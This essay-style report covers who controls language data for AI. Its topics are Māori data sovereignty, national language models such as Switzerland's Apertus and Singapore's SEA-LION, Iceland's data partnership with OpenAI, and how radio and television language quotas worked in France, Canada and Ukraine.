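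Defenders of the people's claim can cite an earlier case of words being taken. In 2019, Air New Zealand angered Indigenous leaders by trying to trademark a logo containing "kia ora", a common Māori greeting. That trademark would have let the airline stop others from using the logo, whereas a model trained on te reo Māori doesn't stop anyone from speaking the language. The harm from a model is less direct. A company may earn money from the language, spread mistakes in it, or drive a local product out of business. These are good reasons to demand payment and a say over quality, but weaker reasons to forbid all use.

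A community's claim is much stronger over a particular archive than over a whole language. Elders spoke to Te Hiku because they trusted it to use the recordings for the language and its people. Selling the recordings to a company they had never heard of would break that trust, whoever owns the language. The claim also depends on history. Schools and governments tried to stamp out te reo, and Māori rebuilt it largely by themselves. The speakers of Spanish do not all share such a history, and neither do those of Swahili, which people of many ethnic groups use across several countries. A single organisation claiming to control either language would have little basis for doing so.

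Even where a people clearly has a claim, its representatives may not speak for everyone. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, and its own test favours the Māori of the far north. About 887,000 people called themselves Māori in the 2023 census, according to a University of Waikato report, and no single body decides for all of them whether Siri should speak their language. Māori in Auckland or Sydney, who seldom hear te reo on the street, may want it on their phones more than people in Kaitāia do, but nobody seems to have asked them.

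Māori technologists also differ in emphasis. Craig wants the data to stay in Māori hands. Dan Te Whenua Walker, interviewed by Tukaki in *Who Owns the Future?* (2026), wants Māori to help shape AI instead of merely consuming it. The two positions may be compatible, but a company that wanted permission could quote Walker and ignore Craig. Companies choose their partners and will naturally prefer a representative who agrees to their request.

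These objections apply to every representative body, including parliaments, and people don't usually conclude that nobody may represent them. But the objections show that a community body needs a way for members to challenge its decisions, and that it should have less power where members disagree more. The CARE preference for local rules helps a little, since a tribe is easier to consult than a whole people, but it also means that neighbouring tribes who share a language may give a developer different answers.

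### Payment, access or a veto

A community that refuses one offer can still negotiate another, but the terms it can get depend on the developer's alternatives. If replacing each of Te Hiku's 400 hours of labelled speech took ten hours of work, paid at the $18 an hour that SEA-Guard's reviewers earned, the total would be $72,000. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, so ordinary speech gives a community little bargaining power. Recordings of native speakers born before 1930 give it more, because the youngest of that generation are now in their late nineties and a developer couldn't make new recordings at any price.

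Running Wolf has suggested a data cooperative, in which several communities would pool their data and be paid for its use. The cooperative would have more to offer than any single community and could afford a lawyer. Even $1 million divided among 190,000 speakers is only about $5 each, though, so the cooperative would do more good by spending the money on transcribers and teachers.

Access may be worth more to a community than money. The community could ask for free use of the finished model, the right to correct it, or a promise to support its dialects for ten years. It could also offer tests instead of training data. Te Hiku keeps its test private and has run Whisper on it, so it could tell OpenAI how badly the model handled elders' speech without sharing any recordings. OpenAI can't produce that measurement itself, and speakers would get a better product if it acted on the results.

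A community veto makes sense for material that the community gathered in confidence or regards as sacred. This restricts outsiders little, because they can still record willing speakers themselves. A veto over everything written in a language would stop speakers who want to contribute from doing so, and no community could enforce it on the open web. For public text, communities have a better case for being told what a developer used, having a say over quality, and receiving a share of the money when a company sells a product built mainly on their language than they do for a veto.

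Individual members can be allowed to opt out of a community's decision, whether it is to share data or to withhold it. A person who records speech for a community archive could decide whether outside companies may receive it, with the default set to no. Someone who disagrees with the archive's refusal to share could give her own recordings to another collection. Neither choice should bind her neighbours, but conversations and family stories belong to more than one person, so someone would still have to settle disagreements between relatives.

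## National and regional language models

States have more options than a tribal broadcaster. A national language model is one that a state or group of states builds or funds to serve its own languages. A government that pays for one can decide its language mix, and can either train it from scratch or continue the pretraining of an open model. A government can also leave the work to a frontier developer and supply text and feedback in the national language. These options differ greatly in cost and in how many decisions the state can change.

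| Route | What the state decides | What it takes from others | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch (Switzerland's Apertus) | The whole mix, the filters, the rules on consent | Web crawls, ready-made corpora, the basis of its tokenizer | About 6 million chip-hours |
| Continued pretraining (Singapore's SEA-LION) | The text added at the end, the post-training | The original mix, the tokenizer, most of the model's knowledge | About 8,700 chip-hours |
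| Supplying a developer (Iceland and OpenAI) | Which texts and tests to hand over | Everything else | None for pretraining |

### Training from scratch in Switzerland

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English, compared with an estimated 10% for current models generally, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

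The developers raised the non-English total, but *Apertus* explains that they kept each of the other languages at its natural frequency on the web, without temperature sampling. German gets a large share because people in Germany publish so much online, while Romansh, a Swiss national language with some tens of thousands of speakers, gets a small one because little Romansh text exists. The developers could have repeated the Romansh text many times, but the EPFL experiments with language mixes suggest that this might have done more harm than good. Instead, they wrote a separate set of Romansh examples for post-training, which covered 149 languages.

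The Swiss team behind Apertus was unusually strict about opt-outs. Makers of web corpora who respect robots.txt files normally check them only when they crawl a site, so a page copied in 2015 stays in the corpus even if its owner blocks AI crawlers ten years later. The Swiss team checked the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the million English and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. If the team couldn't reach a robots.txt file for a site, it kept the text.

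Excluding sites that block crawlers removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest from the training data. The loss of quality may have been greater, since better sources block crawlers more often. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that truly open models have to do without some data and that this hurts their performance.

Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the developers continued training the first version, using 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, which brought its total to 17 trillion, and 4 trillion more for the 8-billion-parameter model. The new data includes images and audio. The Swiss National AI Institute's public summary for this version describes data collected up to April 2026, but the retroactive deletions still use the list from January 2025. A newspaper that first blocked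 AI crawlers in mid-2025 may therefore still have older articles in the corpus. Even an up-to-date list couldn't have removed what the model had already learned from those articles in version 1.0.

The main training run for the original 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million chip-hours. The team estimates that a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 chips and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the main run would cost $18 million, which many governments could afford. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the smaller model.

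Even so, "from scratch" describes only the model's parameters. The web text comes from Common Crawl corpora that others had already filtered, the tokenizer builds on one from the French company Mistral, and version 1.5 adds an Nvidia corpus. Switzerland could have changed any of these, but replacing all of them would have cost far more. The first version was also trained on little specifically Swiss text. The technical report lists possible Swiss sources that the team had not used in pretraining, though version 1.5 adds Swiss court decisions.

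### Continued pretraining in Singapore

AI Singapore builds on other developers' models and often switches which ones it uses. It has built versions of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *OpenSeal* (2026). It has also adapted Apertus. Its latest report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), describes two models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters.

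Continued pretraining of the larger model on 33.5 billion tokens used 32 chips for less than eight days, and post-training used about 112 chips for another day. The total was roughly 8,700 chip-hours, or $26,000 at the price assumed for Apertus, which is about one seven-hundredth of Apertus's cost. The cost was this low because Nvidia had already paid for the original training.

These are the larger model's overall scores on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite, where zero is roughly what guessing would achieve:

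| Language | Nvidia's original | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

Burmese and Tamil gained most because the original model was so poor at them. Filipino gained four points although the continued-pretraining corpus had no Filipino component, perhaps through transfer from other languages or because the post-training examples, which were split equally among the languages, included it. The developers then merged the result with Nvidia's own post-trained model, so the scores can't show how much the new language mix contributed.

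After adaptation, the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on the knowledge tests fell from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay and from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese, and it still did no better than guessing on Burmese culture. The larger model's knowledge scores rose in every language tested.

Some of Nvidia's choices also affect Singapore's models. The Nemotron tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, which makes the models slower and more expensive to use in those languages. AI Singapore kept it because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the model that depend on it. During post-training, the new models learned to follow the preferences of a teacher model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Thai is one of the languages Nvidia had dropped from that model's list. The larger SEA-LION model still improved in Thai, but the smaller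 one didn't.

A state that adapts a model can also leave out speakers of some languages. Both the Gemma and Qwen versions of SEA-LION v4 had continued pretraining in Filipino, which more than 80 million people speak. Version 4.8 did not, and Filipino speakers had no more say in that change than they have in Nvidia's decisions.

### Supplying OpenAI from Iceland

About 350,000 people speak Icelandic. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to offer them the language data the country had collected. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company.

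OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how 40 volunteers gave feedback on GPT-4. They compared four answers to each prompt, picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer, which OpenAI then used for post-training. OpenAI says that 100 examples were enough to produce results, whereas 300,000 had not been enough to teach GPT-3 grammatical Icelandic. Much of that difference is probably because GPT-4 was already far better at Icelandic than GPT-3. After the first round of feedback, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes and got cultural facts wrong.

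Iceland then provided text. By September 2024 it had made over 4 billion words available to OpenAI, along with tests of Icelandic, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024) from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs. At two tokens per word, that is about as much text as the corpus behind ATLAS has in Hindi. It would be only about 0.05% of a 15-trillion-token training run, unless OpenAI repeated it.

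Iceland could offer this much because it had prepared for years. Parliament passed a resolution on Icelandic in the digital age in 2014, and from 2019 to 2023 a national programme produced text collections, speech recordings and basic software. The government paid the full cost of designated core projects and refunded companies half of eligible costs for products that used the results. Authors worried about copying and imitation, so the programme reached a compromise with the Writers' Union under which it cuts donated book manuscripts into pieces of about 500 words, shuffles them and by default leaves out the author's name. A model can learn literary Icelandic from these pieces but cannot reproduce a novel from them.

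Unlike Te Hiku, Iceland published the programme's resources under licences that let any company use them for free. That gets the language into as many products as possible, but Iceland can't withdraw the text if a company treats Icelandic badly. The ministry reported that GPT-4 Turbo and all later models had used the data. OpenAI decides how often to use the text, how to filter it and whether to keep it in the next model. Since OpenAI doesn't publish its language mix, Icelanders can't check how much of their text is in its latest models.

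It is also unclear how much the text helped. The ministry says Miðeind's tests showed gradual improvement with each GPT update, but GPT was getting better at most things in those years. A fairer test would compare Icelandic with a related language whose government had supplied no text, such as Faroese. The tests also need checking. The ministry suggested that language communities could produce some of their tests by machine translation, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found clear differences in quality between Icelandic tests written or translated by people and those produced by machines.

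Iceland later added other partners for a different purpose. ETUCE's *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education* reports that a pilot from October 2025 to April 2026 was to give Google's Gemini to about 300 schoolteachers and Anthropic's Claude to about 260 teachers in upper secondary and vocational schools. The *AI Pilot Project* page from Iceland's Directorate of Education and School Services describes the aim as helping teachers plan and prepare lessons. The pilot shows that Iceland doesn't depend on one company, but using a company's model in schools gives the state no control over the language mix of its training data.

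Other governments have taken the same route, including the Welsh Government, whose *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024) announced a data partnership with OpenAI for Welsh. Some Icelanders want more independence. The University of Iceland and Miðeind joined TrustLLM, a three-year European project, funded by a €7 million grant, to build a model for Germanic languages. In *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind* (June 2026), Arnþórsson called public data a national resource and argued that the state must build its own model. That October, a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, some of them about language technology, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026).

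### India, South Korea, Latin America and Pakistan

Larger countries mostly want an AI industry as well as a model. India's government subsidises computing for several developers, including Sarvam and BharatGen. Sarvam-M, which did well in the tests of sycophancy, adapts a Mistral model. In February 2026 Sarvam presented larger models that it had trained from scratch, so India is both adapting foreign models and training its own. The New Delhi testing pledge also puts some pressure on foreign companies.

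In September 2026, South Korea was still running a government-sponsored competition to find the best home-grown model (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). A contest gives the state several suppliers to choose from, but the companies still have to get training text from somewhere. Motif 3's developers, for example, got training text from Nvidia.

Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a regional project to which institutions across Latin America contribute text. The first version, built on Meta's Llama, came out in February 2026. Pooling makes sense for about 20 countries that share Spanish or Portuguese, since models already write both languages well but cover the smaller countries poorly. The project's value therefore depends more on local documents than on the share of Spanish in the training data.

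Pakistan is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 its technology minister said the country was still building Buraq, a model for Urdu and regional languages, and buying computing capacity to process Pakistani data domestically. The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026) gives no release date. The minister emphasized public services and described AI as the last layer to build, after digital identity, payments and data exchange.

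A local brand may reveal little about who made the decisions about a model. In September, Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it. Anyone judging that model's politics would need to look at both companies.

### National models against frontier models

Independent comparisons of national and frontier models are scarce, and most favour frontier models. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus 1.5 against GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the Swiss model had improved but still lagged on how well the sources it retrieved supported its answers, the quality Liip cares about most. Liip warns against reading this as a direct comparison of the two models, and one wrong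 answer about Zurich's population came partly from the search software. Still, Apertus probably trails OpenAI's best models by more than it trails Luna.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. In the Apertus team's own tests, its 70-billion-parameter model also scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Apertus is stronger at translation. Artificialy, which also sells services that use the model, often prefers it to others for translating between Switzerland's four national languages.

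Irish is one small language with a public leaderboard for AI models. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Gemini 3 Flash ranks first, followed by the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The best open model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, beats several widely used closed models. Ireland could therefore get a better starting point by adapting a Chinese model than by training its own, but it would then need to check the model for Chinese political bias.

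Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, topped Miðeind's own Icelandic leaderboard in 2025, ahead of newer Claude models and OpenAI's models. The Icelandic programme's open data may have helped Anthropic too, or Anthropic may have trained a better model. Either way, the partnership with OpenAI didn't guarantee that OpenAI would serve Icelandic best.

AI Singapore's report compares SEA-LION v4.8 only with Nvidia's models, so it doesn't show whether the adapted versions match Gemini or GPT in Burmese or Thai. National models look most promising on local knowledge, where Zhang and colleagues found a larger local-language advantage in regional models. There is no comparable evidence that national models reason better in their languages.

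A state that builds a model also becomes responsible for its safety. On HarmBench, an English test of harmful requests where lower scores are better, the original Apertus 70B scored 31.9 and EuroLLM 22B scored 8.0. The Apertus developers chose not to train the model to resist manipulation, because users of an open model can remove such training, and left that protection to whoever deploys it. On a separate safety test in 12 languages, Apertus scored about as well in Thai and Bengali as in English. Its wide language mix may have helped make those scores similar, but its safeguards are modest in every language.

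### Who uses them

The best evidence of use comes from Switzerland's Apertus, which had passed four million downloads by its first anniversary. Its community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments, which are stronger evidence because downloads can be automated or come from people who try a model once. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages and can avoid sending them to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model in its own newsroom to prepare local political news.

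These uses are real but narrow. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project, and ZüriCityGPT ran on OpenAI models all summer. The four million downloads and 70 deployments don't measure how many Swiss people have talked to Apertus. The developers didn't set out to replace ChatGPT, and most people who want a chatbot will presumably keep using a commercial one.

National models have limited influence on the language mix of frontier models. Training a Swiss model on 40% non-English text doesn't change the mix used to train GPT or Claude. Icelandic text can be added directly to a frontier model's training data, but only if the developer wants it.

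### What the state gains from a weaker model

A second-best model can be useful as insurance. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, told Gordon that countries don't want to depend on a supplier who can cut them off. Governments often don't need the most powerful model, and Votee spent only about $250,000 on training its own. Nobody abroad can switch off an open model that a state runs on its own computers. But the model will fall behind unless someone keeps training it, and the next version may depend on a foreign company again. AI Singapore has reduced this risk by learning to adapt models from several suppliers.

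A state that builds its own model also gains people who know how such models work. AI Singapore could trace part of its model's weakness in Tamil to the tokenizer because its engineers had trained and tested the model. A ministry that only buys subscriptions would see the bad Tamil but have to rely on the supplier to explain it. Such people also help a state test frontier models and negotiate with their developers.

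There is less evidence that national models give countries bargaining power with frontier developers. No frontier developer is known to have changed its language mix because a country built a rival. Small countries have the least leverage. Writing for Norway's Language Council in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, Teigland (2026) argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models because they are a fairly small market and their interests don't always match those of the technology giants. Together they would at least have more text and money than Iceland has alone.

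Public corpora may be the best value. Iceland's collections can improve a local model, a Nordic one and every frontier model whose developer uses them, and they will still exist when today's models are obsolete. Paying first for good text and reliable tests therefore seems sensible for a small country, followed by adapting an open model where confidentiality or local knowledge matters. Training from scratch makes more sense for a large country or a group of countries, or where research needs complete knowledge of the training data. Teo gave that last reason for choosing Apertus as a base. Training from scratch also takes money and chips that could be used for other things, and Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, which has caused some debate there.

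### Minorities inside a national model

The main objection to national models is that they move the decision from a company to a government, which may be no fairer to the people affected. A government could favour the official language over minority ones or train the model on its own version of history. A minority with little influence on OpenAI may have just as little on its own ministry of education, and a government has more reason than a foreign company to care what the model tells citizens about separatism or a past massacre.

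Switzerland is a good test of the objection because it has a clear German-speaking majority, three other national languages, and a model whose training data anyone can inspect. The government could have favoured the majority by giving German extra weight, but the developers kept languages at their web proportions. They also wrote extra post-training examples for Romansh, the smallest national language, and included Swiss German dialects. The model's most prominent public user is the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino.

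The web's proportions aren't neutral, though. They heavily favour German, French and Italian over Romansh, and most of the text in those three languages comes from Germany, France and Italy. Apertus also lacks quality and toxicity filters for Romansh, because the team built them only for languages with much more text. Romansh speakers got less careful treatment because there are so few of them, as happens in commercial models, even though no Swiss majority excluded them.

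Switzerland's model, Apertus, has two protections against political influence. Universities built it rather than a ministry, and they published both the data and a charter for how it should respond, including on controversial subjects. A historian who suspects that a source is missing can look for it. Swissinfo has reported biases in Apertus too, but critics can trace them further than they could in a closed model.

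Few governments would have made the same choices. Switzerland has long shared power among its language groups, so its good result is better evidence about Swiss institutions than about national models in general. Pakistan will be a harder test. In its 2023 census, fewer than one in ten people gave Urdu, the national language, as their mother tongue, while more than a third gave Punjabi. The phrase "Urdu and regional languages" could mean a model that works well in Punjabi, Pashto and Sindhi, or an Urdu model with a few translated sentences in each.

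Minority languages can also lose out without anyone intending it. In the SEA-LION v4.8 mix, Indonesian has a total sampling weight of 12, while Javanese, the first language of tens of millions of Indonesians, has 0.25. Indonesian gets instruction data and translation pairs, but Javanese gets only translation pairs. The likely reason is a shortage of good Javanese data. The SEA-HELM benchmark doesn't test Javanese, so its scores don't show whether the model got better or worse for Javanese speakers.

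A government that funds a model can guard against this by publishing how much training text is in each of the country's languages, testing the model in all of them, and having speakers from outside the government judge the answers. It should also publish its sources for history and politics, since state-controlled text can influence a model even when nobody intends it to. Switzerland already does much of this for its data. Pakistan could commit to the same before it releases Buraq, while the mix is still easy to change.

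## What language quotas in broadcasting show

A government that doesn't want to build a model could order companies to train theirs on more text in its language. No country seems to have done so, but several have imposed similar rules on radio and television. These language quotas set a legal minimum share of output, such as airtime, for a given language. France has enforced one on private radio since 1996. Stations have since found weaknesses in it, and lawmakers have fixed some of them.

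### How a quota works

A quota needs a percentage, a definition of what counts, a unit to count in, the hours when it applies, someone to check, and a penalty. *La radio en 2024* (2025), from France's national music centre (CNM), explains the French rules. Canada's regulator, the CRTC, publishes its own in *French-language music and Canadian content on radio*, and UNIAN's *Special quotas for radio stations to promote Ukrainian songs enforced today* summarises Ukraine's law.

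| | France | Canada's French-language stations | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of songs | 40% as a general rule, with exceptions | 65% of popular vocal music | 35%, after two lower steps |
| What counts | More than half of the sung text is in French or a regional language of France | French-language songs | Ukrainian-language songs |
| Unit | Plays of at least two minutes, or the whole song if it is shorter | Songs played in full | Songs played |
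| Hours | From between 6 and 7 am, depending on the day, to 10.30 pm | The whole week, with at least 55% on weekdays from 6 am to 6 pm for commercial stations | The whole day, and again within 7 am–2 pm and 3–10 pm |

Some of these definitions are less formal than they seem. In Canada, half of a song's lyrics must be in French for it to count as French-language. But a music industry representative told MPs that this test is only the regulator's practice and has never been in the regulations, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

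To check compliance with the French quotas, teams of operators listen to every song and record its language by hand. The regulator, Arcom, calculates each station's share of French-language songs every month and judges it on a quarterly average.

Penalties for missing a quota come slowly. Voltage, a dance music station, had agreed to play at least 35% French-language songs. Puremédias' *L'Arcom met en demeure la radio Voltage* (2026) reports that the station played 28.2%, 29.8% and 28.3% in the last three months of 2025. Arcom had already reminded the station several times, and in June 2026, nearly six months after the quarter ended, it issued a formal notice, the last step before a sanction.

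### French songs on French radio

Provendier and Victory (2019), in *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées*, a review for France's National Assembly, report that some private stations played as little as 5% French-language songs before the quota. Parliament passed the quota law in February 1994, and it took full effect in January 1996. Binet explains in *Question écrite n° 57771* that stations had to play 40% French-language songs when many people were listening, and that at least half of those songs had to come from new talent or new productions.

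The state had leverage over private stations because they get their frequencies free and can play recorded music under a statutory licence. Besides protecting the language, lawmakers hoped to support French producers, new artists and musical variety, and a language rule was a legally acceptable way to do so within Europe.

Stations objected that there was too little French-language music to play. In The Christian Science Monitor's *French Radio Quota Gives More Air Time To Native Artists* (1996), the programme director of Fun Radio complained that French artists were scarce and mediocre. French-language music then made up 34% of what the station played. Nearly two years later the share had reached only 36.2%, and the regulator sent the station a warning, according to figures published by the Assemblée nationale. But by 2018, French stations were playing 41% on average. Supply had grown, and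 Provendier and Victory heard that some stations had encouraged French-language music in styles where none had existed.

Stations also found easy ways to comply. Some played sixty French songs in quick succession early in the morning, presumably in short extracts, so the rules now specify hours and a minimum length. Two artists who had each sold too many records to count as "new talent" could qualify again by recording a duet, and Provendier and Victory suggested that the regulator could forbid this.

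Repetition did more damage. A 2014 report to the culture ministry found that some stations filled 75% of their quota with only ten songs. Parliament responded in 2016 by capping how many of those plays count. In a draft published by the Assemblée nationale, the cap applied once a station's ten most-played French songs made up more than half of its French plays. Suppose a station plays 10,000 songs in a month, 4,000 of them French, and its top ten French songs account for 3,000 plays. Only 2,000 of those 3,000 count, so the station's official French share falls from 40% to 30%, and it must play other French songs to make up the difference.

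The cap reduced the repetition of French songs. On four large stations, the number of different French songs rose by 23% to 46%, and very heavy repetition almost disappeared. But the cap didn't apply to foreign songs, so stations went on repeating American hits. Among the 100 most-played songs on French radio, the number in French rose from 33 in 2015 to 46 in early 2019, while the number of French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two.

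No single percentage suits every station, because the share of songs in French varies widely between musical styles. French-language songs make up perhaps 3% of the electronic music catalogue, because French artists in that style mostly sing in English or not at all. Lawmakers therefore created lower quotas for some stations, down to 15% for those that specialise in discovering new music. Even so, Radio Latina had to start playing zouk, a Caribbean style, to find enough songs that counted. Stations can also reduce the number of songs the quota applies to by replacing music with talk at peak times. Many have done so, though Provendier and Victory couldn't tell whether the reason was the quota or competition from streaming.

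The argument over the details continues. In July, Burnod (2026) reported in *Arcom / CNM* that the regulator and the music centre had declined to propose any changes and had sent the two industries back to negotiate.

### Canada's higher quota

Canada's French-language stations have had their own loopholes. Regulations published by the Government of Canada (2011) count only songs broadcast "in their entirety", but let a montage, or medley, count as one complete song. A station could therefore count many English-language hits as one song. The regulator has since closed this loophole, as That Eric Alper's *CRTC Maintains Support For Canadian Artists On Commercial Radio* reports.

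Losing listeners is a bigger problem. Jean-François Leclerc, vice-president of a Quebec radio company, told MPs in November 2025 that in 15 years, French-language music stations in Montreal and Quebec City had lost nearly 60% of their listening time among people aged 18 to 54. He blamed the 65% quota for French-language music, which he said was far above what people want (Standing Committee on Official Languages, *Evidence*, 2025). In a 2015 survey commissioned by broadcasters, French-speaking Quebeckers said their ideal station would play 43% French-language music. Leclerc asked for the quota to be cut to 40%, which he said was the next-highest quota anywhere.

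Judging by his own numbers, the cut seems risky. Of every 100 hours that people once spent listening to these stations, about 40 remain, and 65% of 40 gives 26 hours of French-language music. At a 40% quota, people would have to listen for 65 hours to hear as much, so the stations would need to win back 25 of the 60 lost hours. Nobody has shown that the quota caused that much of the loss, and young people have also left radio in countries without such a rule. As the MP Mario Beaulieu replied, people also come to like music by hearing it, so a lower quota could reduce demand further.

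La Scena Musicale's *CRTC reviews rules for French-language music on the radio* reproduces a 2015 notice in which the regulator described listeners in Montreal and Ottawa-Gatineau moving from French-language stations to English-language ones. In June 2026 the parliamentary committee recommended keeping the 65% quota and adding some French-language music to English-language stations, according to The Wire Report's *MPs ask CRTC to impose French-language content quotas on English-language radio stations* (2026). Witnesses had suggested 5% for the English-language stations. If adopted, the change would make it harder to avoid French-language music by switching stations, but more listeners leave for streaming services, where the quota doesn't apply.

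*Écoute musicale en ligne* (Cyr, 2026) summarises a study by Quebec's commissioner for the French language, which found that only 12% of online listening in Quebec goes to artists who sing in French. This was the lowest share for national-language artists among the places studied, compared with 45% in France, 47% in Italy, 34% in Finland and 25% in Denmark. Half a century of strict radio rules evidently hasn't given Quebeckers a strong preference for French-language music when they choose for themselves, though they might choose even less of it without the quota. The commissioner attributes the low share to a combination of causes, including the small market, good knowledge of English and weak links to other French-speaking countries.

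### Ukraine after 2016

Ukraine started from a much lower base. In 2012, a newspaper counted only 3.4% Ukrainian-language songs on the radio, according to New East Digital Archive's *Ukraine passes language quota for radio*. The law that took effect in November 2016 required 25% in the first year, 30% in the second and 35% in the third, and 50%, 55% and 60% for radio programmes. The gradual increase gave musicians and producers time to respond. The law also set separate daytime minimums, which stopped stations from playing Ukrainian songs only late at night.

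Penalties came sooner in Ukraine than in France. TASS's *Ukraine's National Broadcasting Board issues fine to Public Radio for 0% Urkainian* (2017) reports fines for two stations in July 2017, including one that had played no Ukrainian songs. TASS is a Russian state agency with a motive to make the policy look absurd, but the regulator did have the power to impose such fines.

Ukrainian stations soon exceeded the minimum. Euromaidan Press' *Explosion of new Ukrainian music after introduction of protectionist language quotas* puts the average at 53% of songs, against the required 35%. The quota may have started the change, but it no longer explains the day-to-day choices of a station that plays far more than the law requires.

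For television, a 2017 law set a minimum of 75% Ukrainian on national channels, measured every week within fixed blocks of the day, according to Ukrinform's *Law on language quotas on radio and TV published in Holos Ukrainy*. For the first year, every programme made in Ukraine counted as Ukrainian-language, whatever language people spoke in it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian regulator urges parliament to introduce 75% quota for state language* (2018) reports that the regulator said the law had not met expectations for this reason and asked parliament to end the transition early. About two years after the quota began, the average share of Ukrainian had reached 92%, according to Institute of Mass Information's *National regulator informed of Ukrainian language index on TV attained 92%*. Inter, a large channel, had gone from 37% to 80%.

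These are big changes, but Russia had annexed Crimea and started a war in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Many Ukrainians turned away from Russian songs and programmes by choice, and the government restricted some of this material by means other than quotas. A country at peace shouldn't expect a quota to have the same effect.

### Majority and minority languages

All three quotas protect a language backed by a national or provincial government. French is the majority language in France and in Quebec, and Ukrainian is the sole official language of Ukraine. The quotas' supporters worry about competition from a larger language in a neighbouring country or on the internet. Minority languages within the country face different problems, and a quota for the majority language may not help them. In France, a song in Breton or Basque counts towards the 40%, but a station in Brittany can meet the quota without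 playing one. In Ukraine, about a third of people regarded Russian as their mother tongue when the radio quota passed, and the quota reduced airtime in Russian.

Norway has a true minority quota. Norwegian has two official written standards, and the public broadcaster, NRK, must present at least 25% of its content in the less common one, Nynorsk. A little over a tenth of schoolchildren have Nynorsk as their main written language, so the quota deliberately exceeds their share. NRK missed the target for decades, despite unusually favourable conditions. It is publicly funded, and parliament can instruct it directly. People who write the majority standard also understand Nynorsk easily, so they have little reason to switch off. A 25% quota for Sámi, which most Norwegians don't understand, would drive much of the audience away.

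Governments more often pay for a separate channel when most viewers don't understand the language. Before 1982, broadcasters in Wales fitted Welsh-language programmes between English ones. This pleased neither group, and some English speakers pointed their aerials at transmitters in England. S4C opened in 1982 and put the Welsh programmes on one channel. It now costs around £90 million a year, or nearly £170 for each of the 538,000 Welsh speakers counted in Wales in the 2021 census.

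New Zealand has a public agency that funds Māori-language programmes and tribal radio stations, and a Māori television channel opened in 2004. This kind of funding leaves recordings that can be used later. Decades of tribal broadcasting gave Te Hiku Media the archive of elders' speech that later made its speech recogniser possible. A quota sets how broadcasters divide their airtime, but it doesn't by itself fund such recordings.

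Funding a channel hasn't guaranteed more speakers either. About 19% of people in Wales spoke Welsh in 1981 and 17.8% in 2021. Schools, migration and family life probably matter more than television, and the fall might have been steeper without S4C. Even if the channel doesn't increase the number of speakers, it has some value because it gives Welsh speakers news, drama and children's programmes in their own language.

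### What research can attribute to quotas

Quotas most directly affect what stations play, and there is good evidence of this effect. The share of French-language songs on French stations rose from as little as 5% to around 40%, and the 2016 cap quickly changed how often stations repeated songs. It is much harder to show that quotas changed what people choose to listen to, let alone which language they speak.

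*Pop Internationalism*, a study of half a century of music charts by the economists Ferreira and Waldfogel, found that people's preference for domestic music had risen sharply in the preceding decade. It suggests that radio quotas may explain part of the rise, but other causes could produce the same pattern. George and a co-author compared Germany, where official music videos had been blocked on YouTube since 2009, with Austria, where people could watch them. Access to YouTube made the charts more similar to American ones, but it also helped domestic music without any quota, because songs entered and left the charts faster.

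Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that domestic music had a considerably lower share online than offline in France and Canada. One explanation is that quotas push its share on radio above what people would choose for themselves. But online listeners were also younger, and young people may prefer more foreign music. Nesta saw no such difference in Australia and New Zealand, which also have airplay quotas.

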